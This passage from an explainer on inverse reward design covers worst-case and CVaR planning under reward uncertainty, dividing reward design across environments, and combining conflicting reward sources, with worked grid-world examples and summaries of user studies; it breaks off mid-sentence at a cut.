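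### What sets a proxy apart from a demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard IRD and IRL as complementary. In both, the robot infers a reward it cannot observe. In IRL it does so from behaviour, and in IRD from a reward function and the environment someone wrote it for.

Learning from demonstrations also requires the person to produce good behaviour herself, whereas a reward designer has to recognise good behaviour and find weights that lead the robot to it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* notes that in complex situations a supervisor may be able to recognise the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it.

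In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described how a company might develop a robot to tidy living rooms. The company builds a warehouse of mock-up homes, and its engineers adjust the reward and the planning method until the robot behaves well there. The engineers don't have to steer the robot through the task, but they do have to run it many times, and a person who could show it how to tidy a room might find that easier. Hadfield-Menell also suggested that AI researchers settled on reward functions to communicate goals for a reason, and that a reward function may be an "information-dense" source of evidence about what its author wants.

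Designers and demonstrators also make different kinds of mistakes. A demonstrator who takes a wrong turn may get the next demonstration right, but a designer who gets a weight wrong sends the robot down the wrong route every time it runs. The IRL version can't represent this repeated error because it treats a larger β as more demonstrations, each with the same chance of a mistake.

Even the exact calculation discards some information, because it treats two proxies that produce the same training behaviour as the same evidence. Mindermann and colleagues make use of this. Many reward functions share the same best policy, which is a major problem for IRL, but it also lets them discard most of the possible proxies while keeping most of the possible behaviours.

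The IRL version discards more, because it ignores which rewards the designer could choose. Suppose the training environment contains the lava route from the earlier example, with features (0, 2, 2), but the manufacturer has built a heavy lava penalty into every reward Alice can write. She can choose a proxy that leads to dirt or one that leads to grass, but neither sends the robot over lava. Her choice of dirt is therefore no evidence about lava, and the exact calculation gives all three candidates that penalize grass the same likelihood, 0.881. The IRL version treats the lava route as something she could have demonstrated and didn't. The candidate that heavily penalizes lava keeps its 0.881, but the one that doesn't penalize lava drops to 0.117. The robot would conclude that Alice probably dreads lava, although she had no way to indicate otherwise.

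In the IRL version, the robot's own errors can also be mistaken for the designer's wishes. The approximately optimal robot follows the dirt route only 88% of the time when it runs on the proxy (−2, −1, 0). If the other proxy is (0, −1, 0), a designer who hated grass twice as much, with true weights (−4, −2, 0), would be even more likely to pick the first proxy, and the exact likelihood rises from 0.821 to 0.955. But the IRL version treats the robot's trips over grass as part of the designer's imagined demonstrations. Its likelihood falls from 0.694 to 0.610 because someone who hated grass that much would rarely have crossed it.

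## Acting when the reward is uncertain

However the robot computes its posterior, it still has to choose a route, and a posterior does not by itself make it careful. The usual way to act under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected reward, which means averaging a route's score over the candidates according to their probabilities. For a linear reward,

E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

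A route has the same features whichever candidate reward is true, so the robot can average the candidates' weights and plan as though the average were the known reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this ignores the uncertainty the inference was meant to recover. A robot that thinks lava could be worth anything from −10 to +10, with an average of 0, behaves exactly like one that is certain lava is worth 0.

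In the two-route example, after seeing the designer's choice (with β = 1), the robot was almost sure that she disliked grass but had learned nothing about lava. Suppose it is now in a test environment with two routes to the target. The lava shortcut has features (0, 2, 1), so it takes two steps and crosses one cell of lava. The dirt detour has features (0, 5, 0).

| True weights (grass, length, lava) | Posterior | Lava shortcut | Dirt detour |
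|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1, 0) | 0.319 | −2 | −5 |
| (−2, −1, −10) | 0.319 | −12 | −5 |
| (−2, −1, +10) | 0.319 | +8 | −5 |
| (0, −1, 0) | 0.043 | −2 | −5 |
| Expected reward | | −2 | −5 |
| Worst case | | −12 | −5 |

The lava weight is equally likely to be −10 or +10, so its average is 0. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore crosses the lava, following the same route as a robot that skips inference and treats a proxy with a zero lava weight as the true reward.

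A robot that plans for expected reward would take the detour around the lava if the average lava weight in the prior were below −3. But it would do so because lava was bad on average under the prior, and it would take the same detour if it were certain that the weight equaled that average.

### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and judge each route by the weights in the sample that give it the lowest score. It then takes the route whose lowest score is highest:

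ξ* = the ξ that maximises min_i w_i · φ(ξ)

If the sample includes all four candidates, the shortcut's worst case is −12 and the detour's is −5, so the robot takes the detour.

A larger sample makes the robot more cautious. With five draws from this posterior, there is about a 15% chance that none of them is the candidate that heavily penalizes lava, in which case the robot crosses the lava. With ten draws, the chance is about 2%. Hadfield-Menell relates the method to *value at risk*, a measure from finance that scores a gamble by a low percentile of its possible outcomes. A larger sample corresponds to a lower percentile.

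The robot can also look for the worst case separately at each time step and add up the results:

ξ* = the ξ that maximises Σ_t min_i w_i · φ(s_t)

where s_t is the state at time t. This is more cautious, because a different candidate can supply the worst case at each step. Suppose a two-step shortcut crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, and two candidates remain. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, the other gives lava +10 and ice −10, and both subtract 1 per step. Over the whole trajectory, the lava and the ice cancel under either candidate, so the shortcut's worst case is −2 and it beats a five-step detour. Step by step, the robot counts −11 for the lava cell and −11 for the ice cell. The shortcut now scores −22, although no candidate makes it that bad, and the robot goes round.

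Planning is also simpler when the robot takes the worst case at each time step. Each cell then has one fixed, pessimistic reward, and an ordinary planning method can find the best route. If the robot takes the worst case over a whole trajectory instead, a cell's contribution depends on the rest of the route, so the problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a method based on linear programming for that case.

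### The worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same constant to a feature's value on every route never changes which route an expected-reward planner chooses, but it can change which route a worst-case planner chooses.

Suppose the robot's software measures every route relative to the lava shortcut. The shortcut's features become (0, 0, 0), and the detour's become (0, 3, −1). The shortcut now scores 0 under every candidate. The detour scores +7 if the designer dreads lava, −3 if she doesn't mind it and −13 if she wants the robot to cross it. The worst-case planner therefore picks the shortcut, even though neither the world nor the robot's beliefs have changed. In general, this planner picks an option whose features are all zero unless some other option scores higher under every sampled candidate.

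Hadfield-Menell attributes the problem to the constant in the reward function, which the robot cannot learn. A worst-case planner compares scores across samples, so the samples need a common reference point. He suggests that exact inference would avoid this problem because the symmetries in the posterior would cancel. The example gives a reason to doubt that, since its posterior is exact and the robot's choice still flips.

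The remedy is to subtract a number c_i from every score that the weights w_i produce:

ξ* = the ξ that maximises min_i [w_i · φ(ξ) − c_i]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three choices for c_i.

The robot gives its starting state a value of zero under every candidate reward. If the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, staying in that state becomes the safest option, so the robot tries to stay there.

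*Behaviour in training.* Here c_i is w_i · φ̃, the score that the weights w_i give to the robot's average features in training. The robot then tends to fall back on behaviour like that in training. In the example, it trained on a dirt route with features (0, 4, 0), which scores −4 under every candidate. Relative to that route, the shortcut's worst case is −8 and the detour's is −1.

*The other available trajectories.* c_i is log Σ_ξ exp(w_i · φ(ξ)), where the sum is over all trajectories ξ. The adjusted score is then the log-probability that someone with weights w_i would take the trajectory being scored, according to the maximum-entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning. This adjustment controls for the total reward available.

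The table applies these reference points to the example, counting the initial state as (0, 0, 0) and assuming the shortcut and the detour are the only test routes.

| Reference point | Worst case, lava shortcut | Worst case, dirt detour | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | −12 | −5 | detour |
| Behaviour in training | −8 | −1 | detour |
| Other available trajectories | −7.0 | −13.0 | lava |
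| The lava shortcut itself | 0 | −13 | lava |

Comparing each route with the other trajectories leads the robot over the lava because the adjusted score is close to how far a route falls short of the best one available. The shortcut scores 7 points less than the detour if the designer strongly dislikes lava, but the detour scores 13 points less than the shortcut if she wants the robot to cross lava. A robot that tries to limit its largest shortfall will therefore cross.

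How cautious worst-case planning is depends on its reference point. Choosing that point means deciding which behaviour counts as safe, and the posterior contains no information about that.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid version of Alice's problem. The program that generated the maps favoured layouts in which neighbouring cells matched. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

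Before the main experiment, they compared six planners, combining the two ways of taking the worst case with the three reference points. Taking the worst case per time step made the biggest difference and was much more reliable than taking it over a whole trajectory. They attribute this to the robot having only a limited sample of weights. Per time step, different sampled weights can penalise different types of terrain, whereas over a whole trajectory a single set of weights has to capture the worst case for every type. Among the reference points, behaviour in training did best. They believe this is because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

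The main experiment compared a robot that maximises the proxy literally with robots that infer a posterior using one of the two approximations and plan for the worst case.

In the *side-effect* maps, the robot can count lava cells but never encountered one in training. In the *reward-hacking* maps, it has the two sensors whose readings differ only for lava. The robot that infers a posterior assigns equal probability to a reward based on one sensor and the same reward based on the other. Because it plans for the worst case, it goes to a target that both sensors identify. In both kinds of map, the inferring robots entered lava less often than the literal one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the shares in a bar chart, not in the text.

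These maps give the robot convenient labels for the terrain. In a harder version, it sees only a list of 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. The designer has in mind +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets about lava. She can turn these values into a proxy in two ways:

- *Raw observations*: she collects 1,000 examples of the three terrains she knows and fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers.
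- *Classifier features*: she trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and puts her three values on its labels.

With raw observations, the results were much like those on the simpler maps. The robot avoided lava even though it had no feature for it. Some sets of weights on the 50 numbers fit the training behaviour and also happen to give lava a low score. The robot's sample includes some of these, so the worst-case planner avoids lava.

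Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier has no label for lava, so it must give each lava cell one of its other labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as the target. If it did this with one lava cell in twenty, a map with 20 lava cells would contain at least one false target 64% of the time. The literal robot then has a reason to drive into lava. The inferring robots also did worse, because they have to find linear weights that reproduce the training behaviour and work out how uncertain those weights are. That behaviour came from planning on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. Matching the behaviour is much easier when the proxy is already linear in the observations.

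The experiments show that inference combined with worst-case planning can keep a robot out of lava that its designer forgot. They don't show how much each part contributes, because no robot in the comparison used the same posterior to maximise expected reward. The comparison also didn't include a robot that simply avoids any terrain it has not met before. The measure also leaves out whether the robot reached the target and how long a detour it took, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

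### Lava or a pot of gold

A worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also keep away from a giant pot of gold. In the worked example, the robot takes the detour even if the designer would have wanted it to cross, in which case it earns 13 fewer points than it would have by crossing.

How far the agent will go to avoid one lava cell depends on the most extreme lava weight it considers. If the lowest weight is −10, it prefers any detour of up to 11 steps to the shortcut. If the list of candidate weights also contained −100, it would accept a detour of up to 101 steps. The designer's proxy contains no evidence that could correct this dependence.

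Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, criticise worst-case planning as overly cautious, giving the example of a robot that avoids red flooring because it could be lava. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should slow down or change lanes when it detects an unknown object in the road, but a vacuum cleaner needs much less caution with an unfamiliar floor pattern. Even when the stakes are high, a robot that considers only unlikely disasters can behave absurdly, like a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

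Expected reward is only as reliable as the prior behind it, and a prior about terrain that nobody has thought about is not much more than a guess. This is a reason to give bad outcomes extra weight, though not to ignore everything else. Expected reward already takes the stakes into account, since a terrible outcome lowers the average, and if +10 and −10 really were equally likely, crossing the lava would be the better bet.

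Brown and colleagues propose a compromise based on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average score over some worst share of the outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Their planner maximises

λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the user sets. At λ = 1, the planner maximises expected reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst outcomes.

In the example, the worst 10% of outcomes for the lava shortcut all come from the candidate in which the designer dreads lava, so the shortcut's CVaR is −12. Its combined score is −2λ − 12(1 − λ), or −12 + 10λ, while the detour scores −5 whatever λ is. The robot therefore crosses the lava if λ is above 0.7. CVaR also depends on how probable a bad outcome is. If there is only a 1% chance that the designer dreads lava and a 99% chance that she doesn't mind it, the shortcut's CVaR is −3, and the robot crosses even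 at λ = 0. A planner that scores each route by its worst outcome across all the candidates would still take the detour.

Brown and colleagues tried this on a factory whose machines have parts that are expensive to replace. Leaving an old machine alone usually costs little but occasionally costs a lot. When the planner maximised expected reward, it never replaced a part. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. With intermediate values of λ, it gave up a little expected reward, and its worst outcomes were much less severe.

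The second test used a grid of white and red cells. The planner saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells and ended at the exit. It then had to plan a route from a corner the demonstration had not covered, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. The planner that maximised expected reward took the shortcut. The cautious planner, with λ = 0, again behaved differently depending on the reference point. When it measured each route against the demonstration, it avoided red completely. When it used absolute scores, it crossed a red cell, because some of the sampled rewards penalised white cells too, which lowered the longer route's score.

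### Larger environments

Brown and colleagues' method can plan for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop once it has a posterior over rewards, which could come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same trade-off between expected reward and CVaR to continuous states and actions, and describes its method as the first to plan robustly under a distribution of rewards in that setting.

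Getting the posterior is still the harder part. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer one from demonstrations with a neural network. The network learns a probability distribution over the long-run value of each action, and the method computes rewards from those values, so it doesn't have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. They applied it to a simulated lunar lander, motorway driving and two Atari games played from raw pixels. On the Atari games, it performed about as well as a leading method that learns no posterior.

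One of their small experiments closely resembles the lava example. A robot on a grid knows the reward of every cell except one, and the demonstration doesn't show whether it should cross that cell. If the robot goes by the average reward, going through the unknown cell is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so it goes through. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the average reward, going through is worth 2.7, so it goes round.

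Unlike worst-case planning, a penalty on spread like this one can make the robot reject an action that is better in every case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on the 2017 method, describes its aim as choosing actions whose rewards have low variance. But rewards can also vary because some are very good. Suppose the robot knows that lava is worth either 0 or +10, with equal probability. The shortcut then scores −2 or +8, and both beat the detour's −5. The shortcut's average is 3 and its standard deviation is 5, so subtracting two standard deviations gives −7, and the robot takes the detour. A worst-case planner would compare −2 with −5 and take the shortcut.

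Bajgar and colleagues also compared cautious planning with planning for the average reward on 100 random grids of 64 cells, where the demonstrations covered at most 25 cells. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best possible behaviour under the true reward gets 100. With posteriors from a slow but accurate sampling method, planning for the worst 10% of outcomes raised the average score over those outcomes from 59.9 to 62.1, and the score under the true reward hardly changed, going from 75.4 to 75.8. With the faster neural method, the average over the worst outcomes rose from 49.0 to 49.7, but the score under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9.

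These gains are no larger than the statistical uncertainty in the scores, which is between two and four points. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that the fast method estimates the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its average. This matters for any cautious planner, because those extremes determine its choices. They compared cautious and average-reward planning only on grids, so their success on the lunar lander and the Atari games is evidence that the inference scales up, but not that caution improves results there.

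### Asking before crossing

Every planner described so far must choose a route using only its current beliefs about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions. A robot that can ask could learn that the pot of gold is desirable and the lava is not, so it wouldn't have to treat them alike.

Hadfield-Menell analyses a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or veto it. He proves that proposing the action is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing if the person always allows good actions and vetoes bad ones. Proposing is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

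In the lava example, crossing beats the detour by 3 points with probability 0.362 and by 13 points with probability 0.319. It loses by 7 points with probability 0.319. Crossing without asking therefore gains an average of 3.0 points over the detour. If the robot asks first and takes the detour whenever the designer says no, it avoids the loss and gains an average of 5.2 points over the detour, about 2.2 more than if it crosses without asking. If getting an answer reduces the reward by more than 2.2 points, the robot is better off deciding for itself.

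The value of asking also depends on how reliable the person's answers are. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. In the lava example, suppose the designer is equally likely to answer wrongly whatever her true reward is. If that probability is above about 30%, the robot can expect more reward from crossing without asking.

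## Combining proxies written for different environments

A robot that can't ask questions may still have more than one proxy to learn from. Designers usually gather several representative environments and look for one set of reward weights that works in all of them. This *joint* design often takes many rounds of tuning, because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan propose *independent* design, in which the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment and the robot infers a common reward function from them.

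### Multiplying the evidence

The robot reads each proxy with the single-proxy observation model and multiplies the results. For N environments,

P(w* | w̃₁ … w̃_N, M₁ … M_N) ∝ P(w*) × P(w̃₁ | w*, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w*, M_N)

where w̃₁ is the proxy that the designer wrote for environment M₁, and so on.

Suppose the robot knows that Alice's true reward subtracts 1 for each step, but must infer the extra penalty for each cell of grass. It initially assigns equal probability to penalties of 0, 3 and 7. In the first environment, the dirt route takes four steps and the grass route takes two steps, both over grass. In the second, the dirt route takes eight steps and the grass route takes three, one of them over grass. Alice wants the dirt route in the first environment and the grass route in the second. She writes a proxy with a grass penalty of 12 for the first and a proxy with no grass penalty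 for the second.

The table assumes β = 1 and, as in the earlier examples, one available proxy for each route.

| True grass penalty | Likelihood, first proxy | Likelihood, second proxy | Posterior after the first | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.993 | 0.057 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.467 | 0.784 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.476 | 0.108 |

The first proxy nearly rules out indifference to grass but doesn't distinguish a penalty of 3 from a penalty of 7. The second makes 7 unlikely. Together they favour 3, although neither proxy contains that number and neither would work in the other's environment. Averaging the two proxies would give a penalty of 6, which fails in the second environment because the dirt route would score higher (−8) than the grass route (−9). The robot avoids this mistake because it compares the behaviour the proxies produce and ignores the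 size of their weights.

### The independence assumption

Multiplying is correct only if the proxies are *conditionally independent* given the true reward, meaning that Alice writes each one without regard to the others. The proxies can still resemble each other, but only because they all depend on the same true reward.

People can easily break this assumption. Alice might start each proxy from the last one and stop as soon as the result looks passable. Or she might misunderstand one of the controls and make the same mistake in all five proxies, which the robot would treat as five separate confirmations. If she reuses her first proxy in a nearly identical environment without checking where the robot goes, she has made only one decision, but the robot still multiplies two likelihoods. Its odds for a penalty of 3 over a penalty of 0 then rise from about 8 to 1 to about 68 to 1.

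He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, also rely on the assumption where it is even less plausible. They use the formula above when the designer writes a separate proxy for each new environment. Their method also has a joint mode, in which she revises a single proxy until it works in the new environment and all the earlier ones. In this mode, the robot treats each revision as independent of those before it, so it counts the evidence from the first environment again with every revision. That would be reasonable if she made new mistakes each time, but someone who revises a proxy normally keeps most of it.

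### The set of feasible rewards

Ratner and colleagues describe how hard an environment is for the designer by its *feasible rewards set*, which contains every reward function that makes the robot produce the desired trajectory, within some tolerance:

F(M, ξ) = { w : d(ξ, ξ_w) ≤ ε }

Here ξ is the desired trajectory in environment M, ξ_w is the best trajectory under the weights w, d measures the distance between two trajectories, and ε is the tolerance. In a grid world, ε is zero, so the two trajectories have to match exactly.

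In the example, any grass penalty above 1 is feasible in the first environment and any penalty below 5 is feasible in the second. An independent designer can pick any number from each range, while a joint designer has to find one number in both, between 1 and 5. With more environments and features, the intersection can become very small even though the feasible set for each environment is large.

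A small intersection makes the designer's task harder, but it gives the robot more information about what she wants. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this idea to a robot that watches someone act optimally in a series of environments. The paper shows that the rewards consistent with the behavior in one environment satisfy a set of linear constraints, so they form a region with flat sides. Each new environment can remove part of that region.

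*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some rewards indistinguishable, whether the person gives demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. In the example, even a thousand proxies written by a perfect designer for the first environment would establish only that the grass penalty is at least 1. A second environment helps if it involves a different trade-off.

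Researchers can measure feasible sets in a small grid world, but the approach does not scale easily. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the corresponding set in inverse reinforcement learning cannot be estimated efficiently in environments with many states, even if they have linear structure.

### Two user studies

Ratner and colleagues tested whether people design better rewards one environment at a time than for all environments together. Participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each tried both methods. They saw the trajectory that was best under a hidden true reward and adjusted a slider for each reward weight until the robot followed that trajectory.

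In the first study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid worlds with different mixtures of terrain. In the independent condition they saw one grid at a time, and in the joint condition they saw all five together. In the second study, 60 people designed rewards for a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Four sliders set how much the reward depended on the distance from the arm's tip to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

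The main measure was *regret*, the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour. For the grid worlds, Ratner and colleagues calculated it on 100 random grids that the participants had not seen. The robot planned with the average reward weights under its posterior. The aim was to make rewards easier to specify, not to make the robot cautious.

On average across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. All the differences were statistically significant in both studies, though the time saved in the grid worlds was only narrowly so (p = 0.04). The mean ease-of-use rating rose by 134% in the grid worlds, from 2.35 to 5.49, so the increase for the arm must have been much smaller to bring the average down to 84.6%.

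### Was it the division or the inference?

Independent design differs from ordinary joint design in two ways. The designer writes a proxy reward for one environment at a time, and the robot treats these proxies as evidence about the intended reward instead of maximising them directly. If the second difference explained the whole gain, designers could keep using joint design, and only the robot's treatment of the proxy would need to change.

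Ratner and colleagues therefore added a control in which the robot also treated the jointly designed proxy as evidence. They modelled a joint designer as someone who chose the same proxy in every environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M₁ … M_N) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M₁) × … × P(w̃ | w*, M_N)

In the grid worlds, this lowered the regret of joint design, as expected. Independent design still had significantly lower regret in both studies, so the inference alone does not explain its advantage.

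Since only the proxy's behaviour counts in the formula, a participant who found one proxy that produced the desired trajectory in all five grids would have given the robot the same evidence as five separate proxies that each did so in one grid. The remaining gap therefore seems to come from participants who could not find a single proxy that worked in all five.

### When dividing the problem helps

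Three further studies in grid worlds, each with 80 participants, varied the difficulty of the design problem.

One experiment varied the size of the feasible sets and of their intersection. With independent design, people finished an environment sooner if its feasible set was large. With joint design, they also tended to be faster when the intersection was large, but that effect was not significant (p = 0.11). Independent design led to less regret overall, with a clear improvement when the feasible sets were large. When the sets were small, the improvement was smaller and not significant, since each environment was then nearly as hard to solve as the whole collection. Small sets led to lower regret in general, because a designer who finds a reward in a small feasible set reveals more about what she wants.

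Another study varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each grid. Independent design did better than joint design when each grid contained three or four types. With only two types per grid, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, an independent designer had to set every weight every time, as a joint designer does. The pattern was strongest in the ease-of-use ratings. For time and regret, the advantage at three and four types was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

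The last study used sets of three, five, seven and nine grids. Independent design led to less regret and better ratings across these sizes, but it was significantly faster only with five grids. More environments make the joint problem harder, but they also give the independent designer more proxies to write.

Over the three studies, the average saving was 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret, well below the figures from the two main studies. The main grid-world study used five environments that each contained only some of the terrain types, which turned out to be favourable. Ratner and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that independent design "outperforms" joint design, but changed this to "compares favorably" in the published version of *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*.

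The order of the conditions is a smaller worry. In the first grid-world study, every participant did the independent task before the joint one. Practice should have favoured joint design, though tiredness could have worked against it. The arm study varied the order and found the same result.

A more serious limitation is that participants were shown the trajectory they had to produce. This let Ratner and colleagues measure regret against a known true reward, but a real designer has to decide for herself what good behaviour looks like, and she may apply different standards in different environments. Independent design would let her write two proxies that contradict each other, whereas joint design would show her the inconsistency because no single proxy would satisfy her.

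### When the sources contradict each other

Proxies with different weights can be compatible. For example, Alice's grass penalties of 12 and 0 are compatible because a true penalty of 3 makes both choices likely. Two proxies conflict when no candidate reward makes both likely.

Even a consistent designer could produce such a conflict, because independent design assumes, sometimes wrongly, that one reward function can express what she wants in every environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them.

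Perhaps more often, the robot has a wrong model of at least one source. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a person who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Learning from her words would make the robot confident that she wants toast, while learning from her actions would make it confident that she wants cake, so at least one of these inferences is wrong.

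Multiplying the evidence can then give an absurd answer. Suppose the robot considers three candidates: she wants toast, cake or pasta.

| True wish | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her actions | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 0.16 |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.000098 | 0.16 |
| Pasta | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.67 |

The robot concludes that she probably wants pasta, which she has neither asked for nor eaten. Pasta has the largest product because, under each model, the other model's top choice is almost impossible, while pasta is only unlikely. All three products are tiny, which suggests that something is wrong with the models, but the robot loses this evidence when it divides each product by their sum.

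More realistic models of people would reduce the problem, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can make them perfect. Multiplying is still in use. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a method that learns from several types of human feedback at once, each through its own likelihood, so it needs no manual balancing between them. Multiplying the likelihoods does not reveal whether one of them is badly wrong.

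### What a combined posterior should do

When sources conflict, Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the robot consider a broader range of possible rewards than decide which source is right. How broad the range should be depends on how the robot will use it. They have in mind an agent that has to act now but can learn more later, like a household robot that bakes a cake before it knows what colour its owner wants the walls. Until it learns more, the robot should avoid actions that would prevent it from doing what its owner turns out to want.

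They set out four requirements for the posterior, given two input rewards:

- It should include every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other. If a few weights in each input are wrong, and the errors are independent, the true reward is probably one of these mixtures.
- It should include the trade-offs that lie between the inputs. Suppose an assistant can book flights that cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and last nine, five, two and one hours. If one input cares mostly about price and the other mostly about time, they select the first and the last flight. The true reward might favour either of the other two, so the assistant should keep all four open and ask.
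- Where both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the posterior should lead to it too. If both have the robot wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask about soap.
- The behaviours that the two inputs lead to should be about equally common in the posterior, so that an input with large numbers doesn't drown out the other.

The first and third requirements are in tension. A robot that trusts whatever its sources agree on can act without asking, but it has no protection if they agree on a mistake.

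### Multitask inverse reward design

Their method, *multitask inverse reward design* (MIRD), assumes that each input reward produces nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment for some task, though perhaps not the same task. To draw one reward from the posterior, the robot

1. picks a random share b between 0 and 1;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, a share b of them from an agent that pursues the first input and the rest from an agent that pursues the second;
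3. runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as though one person had demonstrated all of it.

Repeating this with new values of b gives a range of rewards. The learning step in (3) finds a reward whose behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations. Every reward in the posterior therefore leads to behaviour whose features are a blend of the two inputs' features:

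φ(w) = b × φ(w̃₁) + (1 − b) × φ(w̃₂)

Because the true reward is linear in the features, the blend's true score lies between those of the two inputs. This guarantees that if following one input would earn 4 points and following the other 10, no reward in the posterior leads to behaviour that earns less than 4. The proof assumes that the agent plans with the same degree of randomness as the model in step 3, and covers only the environment in which the robot ran the simulation.

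Adding the two rewards is common but has no such guarantee. Suppose three outcomes have features (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8, 0). One reward counts only the first feature and the other only the second, so maximizing them leads to the first and second outcomes respectively. Maximizing their sum leads to the third outcome, which scores 1.6 while the other two each score 1, but which lacks the third feature. If that feature was what the person cared about, maximizing either reward alone would have been better than maximizing the sum.

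MIRD meets the third and fourth requirements but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), simulates trajectories from every mixture of the two sets of weights, not just from the two inputs. It meets the first two requirements and the fourth, and a weak form of the third: the posterior has to agree on a behaviour only if all the mixtures do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the robot has to act on the posterior, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the posterior includes the true reward. This matters more in a new environment, where two rewards that agreed in training may no longer agree. But the number of mixtures doubles with each feature on which the inputs differ, so 20 such features give more than a million.

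### The cooking experiments

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both versions with five simpler methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough, which it can then turn into cake or toast. It can't undo any of these steps. Before each step, the agent weighs the reward it expects against how much the step would reduce its ability to satisfy the other rewards in the posterior. It can therefore start a plan and stop when the next step would rule out an outcome that might be valuable.

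In one test, the first input gave 3 points for cake and 0 for toast, the second gave 0 for cake and 3 for toast, and both gave 1 point for pasta. MIRD made dough, which kept the choice between cake and toast open. MIRD-IF left the flour alone, because one mixture of the inputs gives 0 points for both cake and toast, which leaves pasta as the only food worth making. Making dough is right if the inputs can be trusted where they agree, but if single weights may be wrong, it is better to save the flour.

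In another test, both input rewards favoured cake. One was written by hand, and the other was inferred from the cake already in the kitchen, which suggested that the person liked cake. With six of the seven combination methods, the agent made another cake. The seventh modelled each input as the true reward plus normally distributed noise. Its posterior for the cake weight had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which gives a probability of roughly 22% that the person dislikes cake, so the agent did not make another.

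The last test gave toast 1 point under one input and cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points under the other. The agent should have made dough and then stopped. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, it was less likely to go on to make toast than with the other methods, but it sometimes did nothing. The learning step occasionally gave dough a negative reward when the simulated trajectories all ended in toast.

The tests used one toy environment, five random seeds and no human participants. The method also needs a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning for every reward it samples, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect to take too much computation in realistic environments. They consider the in-between trade-offs most important when an agent uses the posterior to choose its questions, but they did not test how well the posteriors work for this.

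## Choosing which question or environment to put to the designer

A robot that can choose its questions can ask about the trade-offs it still has no information about. A single proxy reward leaves many of these unresolved, because it shows which behaviour the designer thinks is best in the training environment but very little about how she ranks the other behaviours.

Alice's flight-booking assistant has this problem. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight, and she stopped adjusting her proxy once the assistant picked the $7 nonstop flight. For the prices in the example to fit together, the training list has to look like this:

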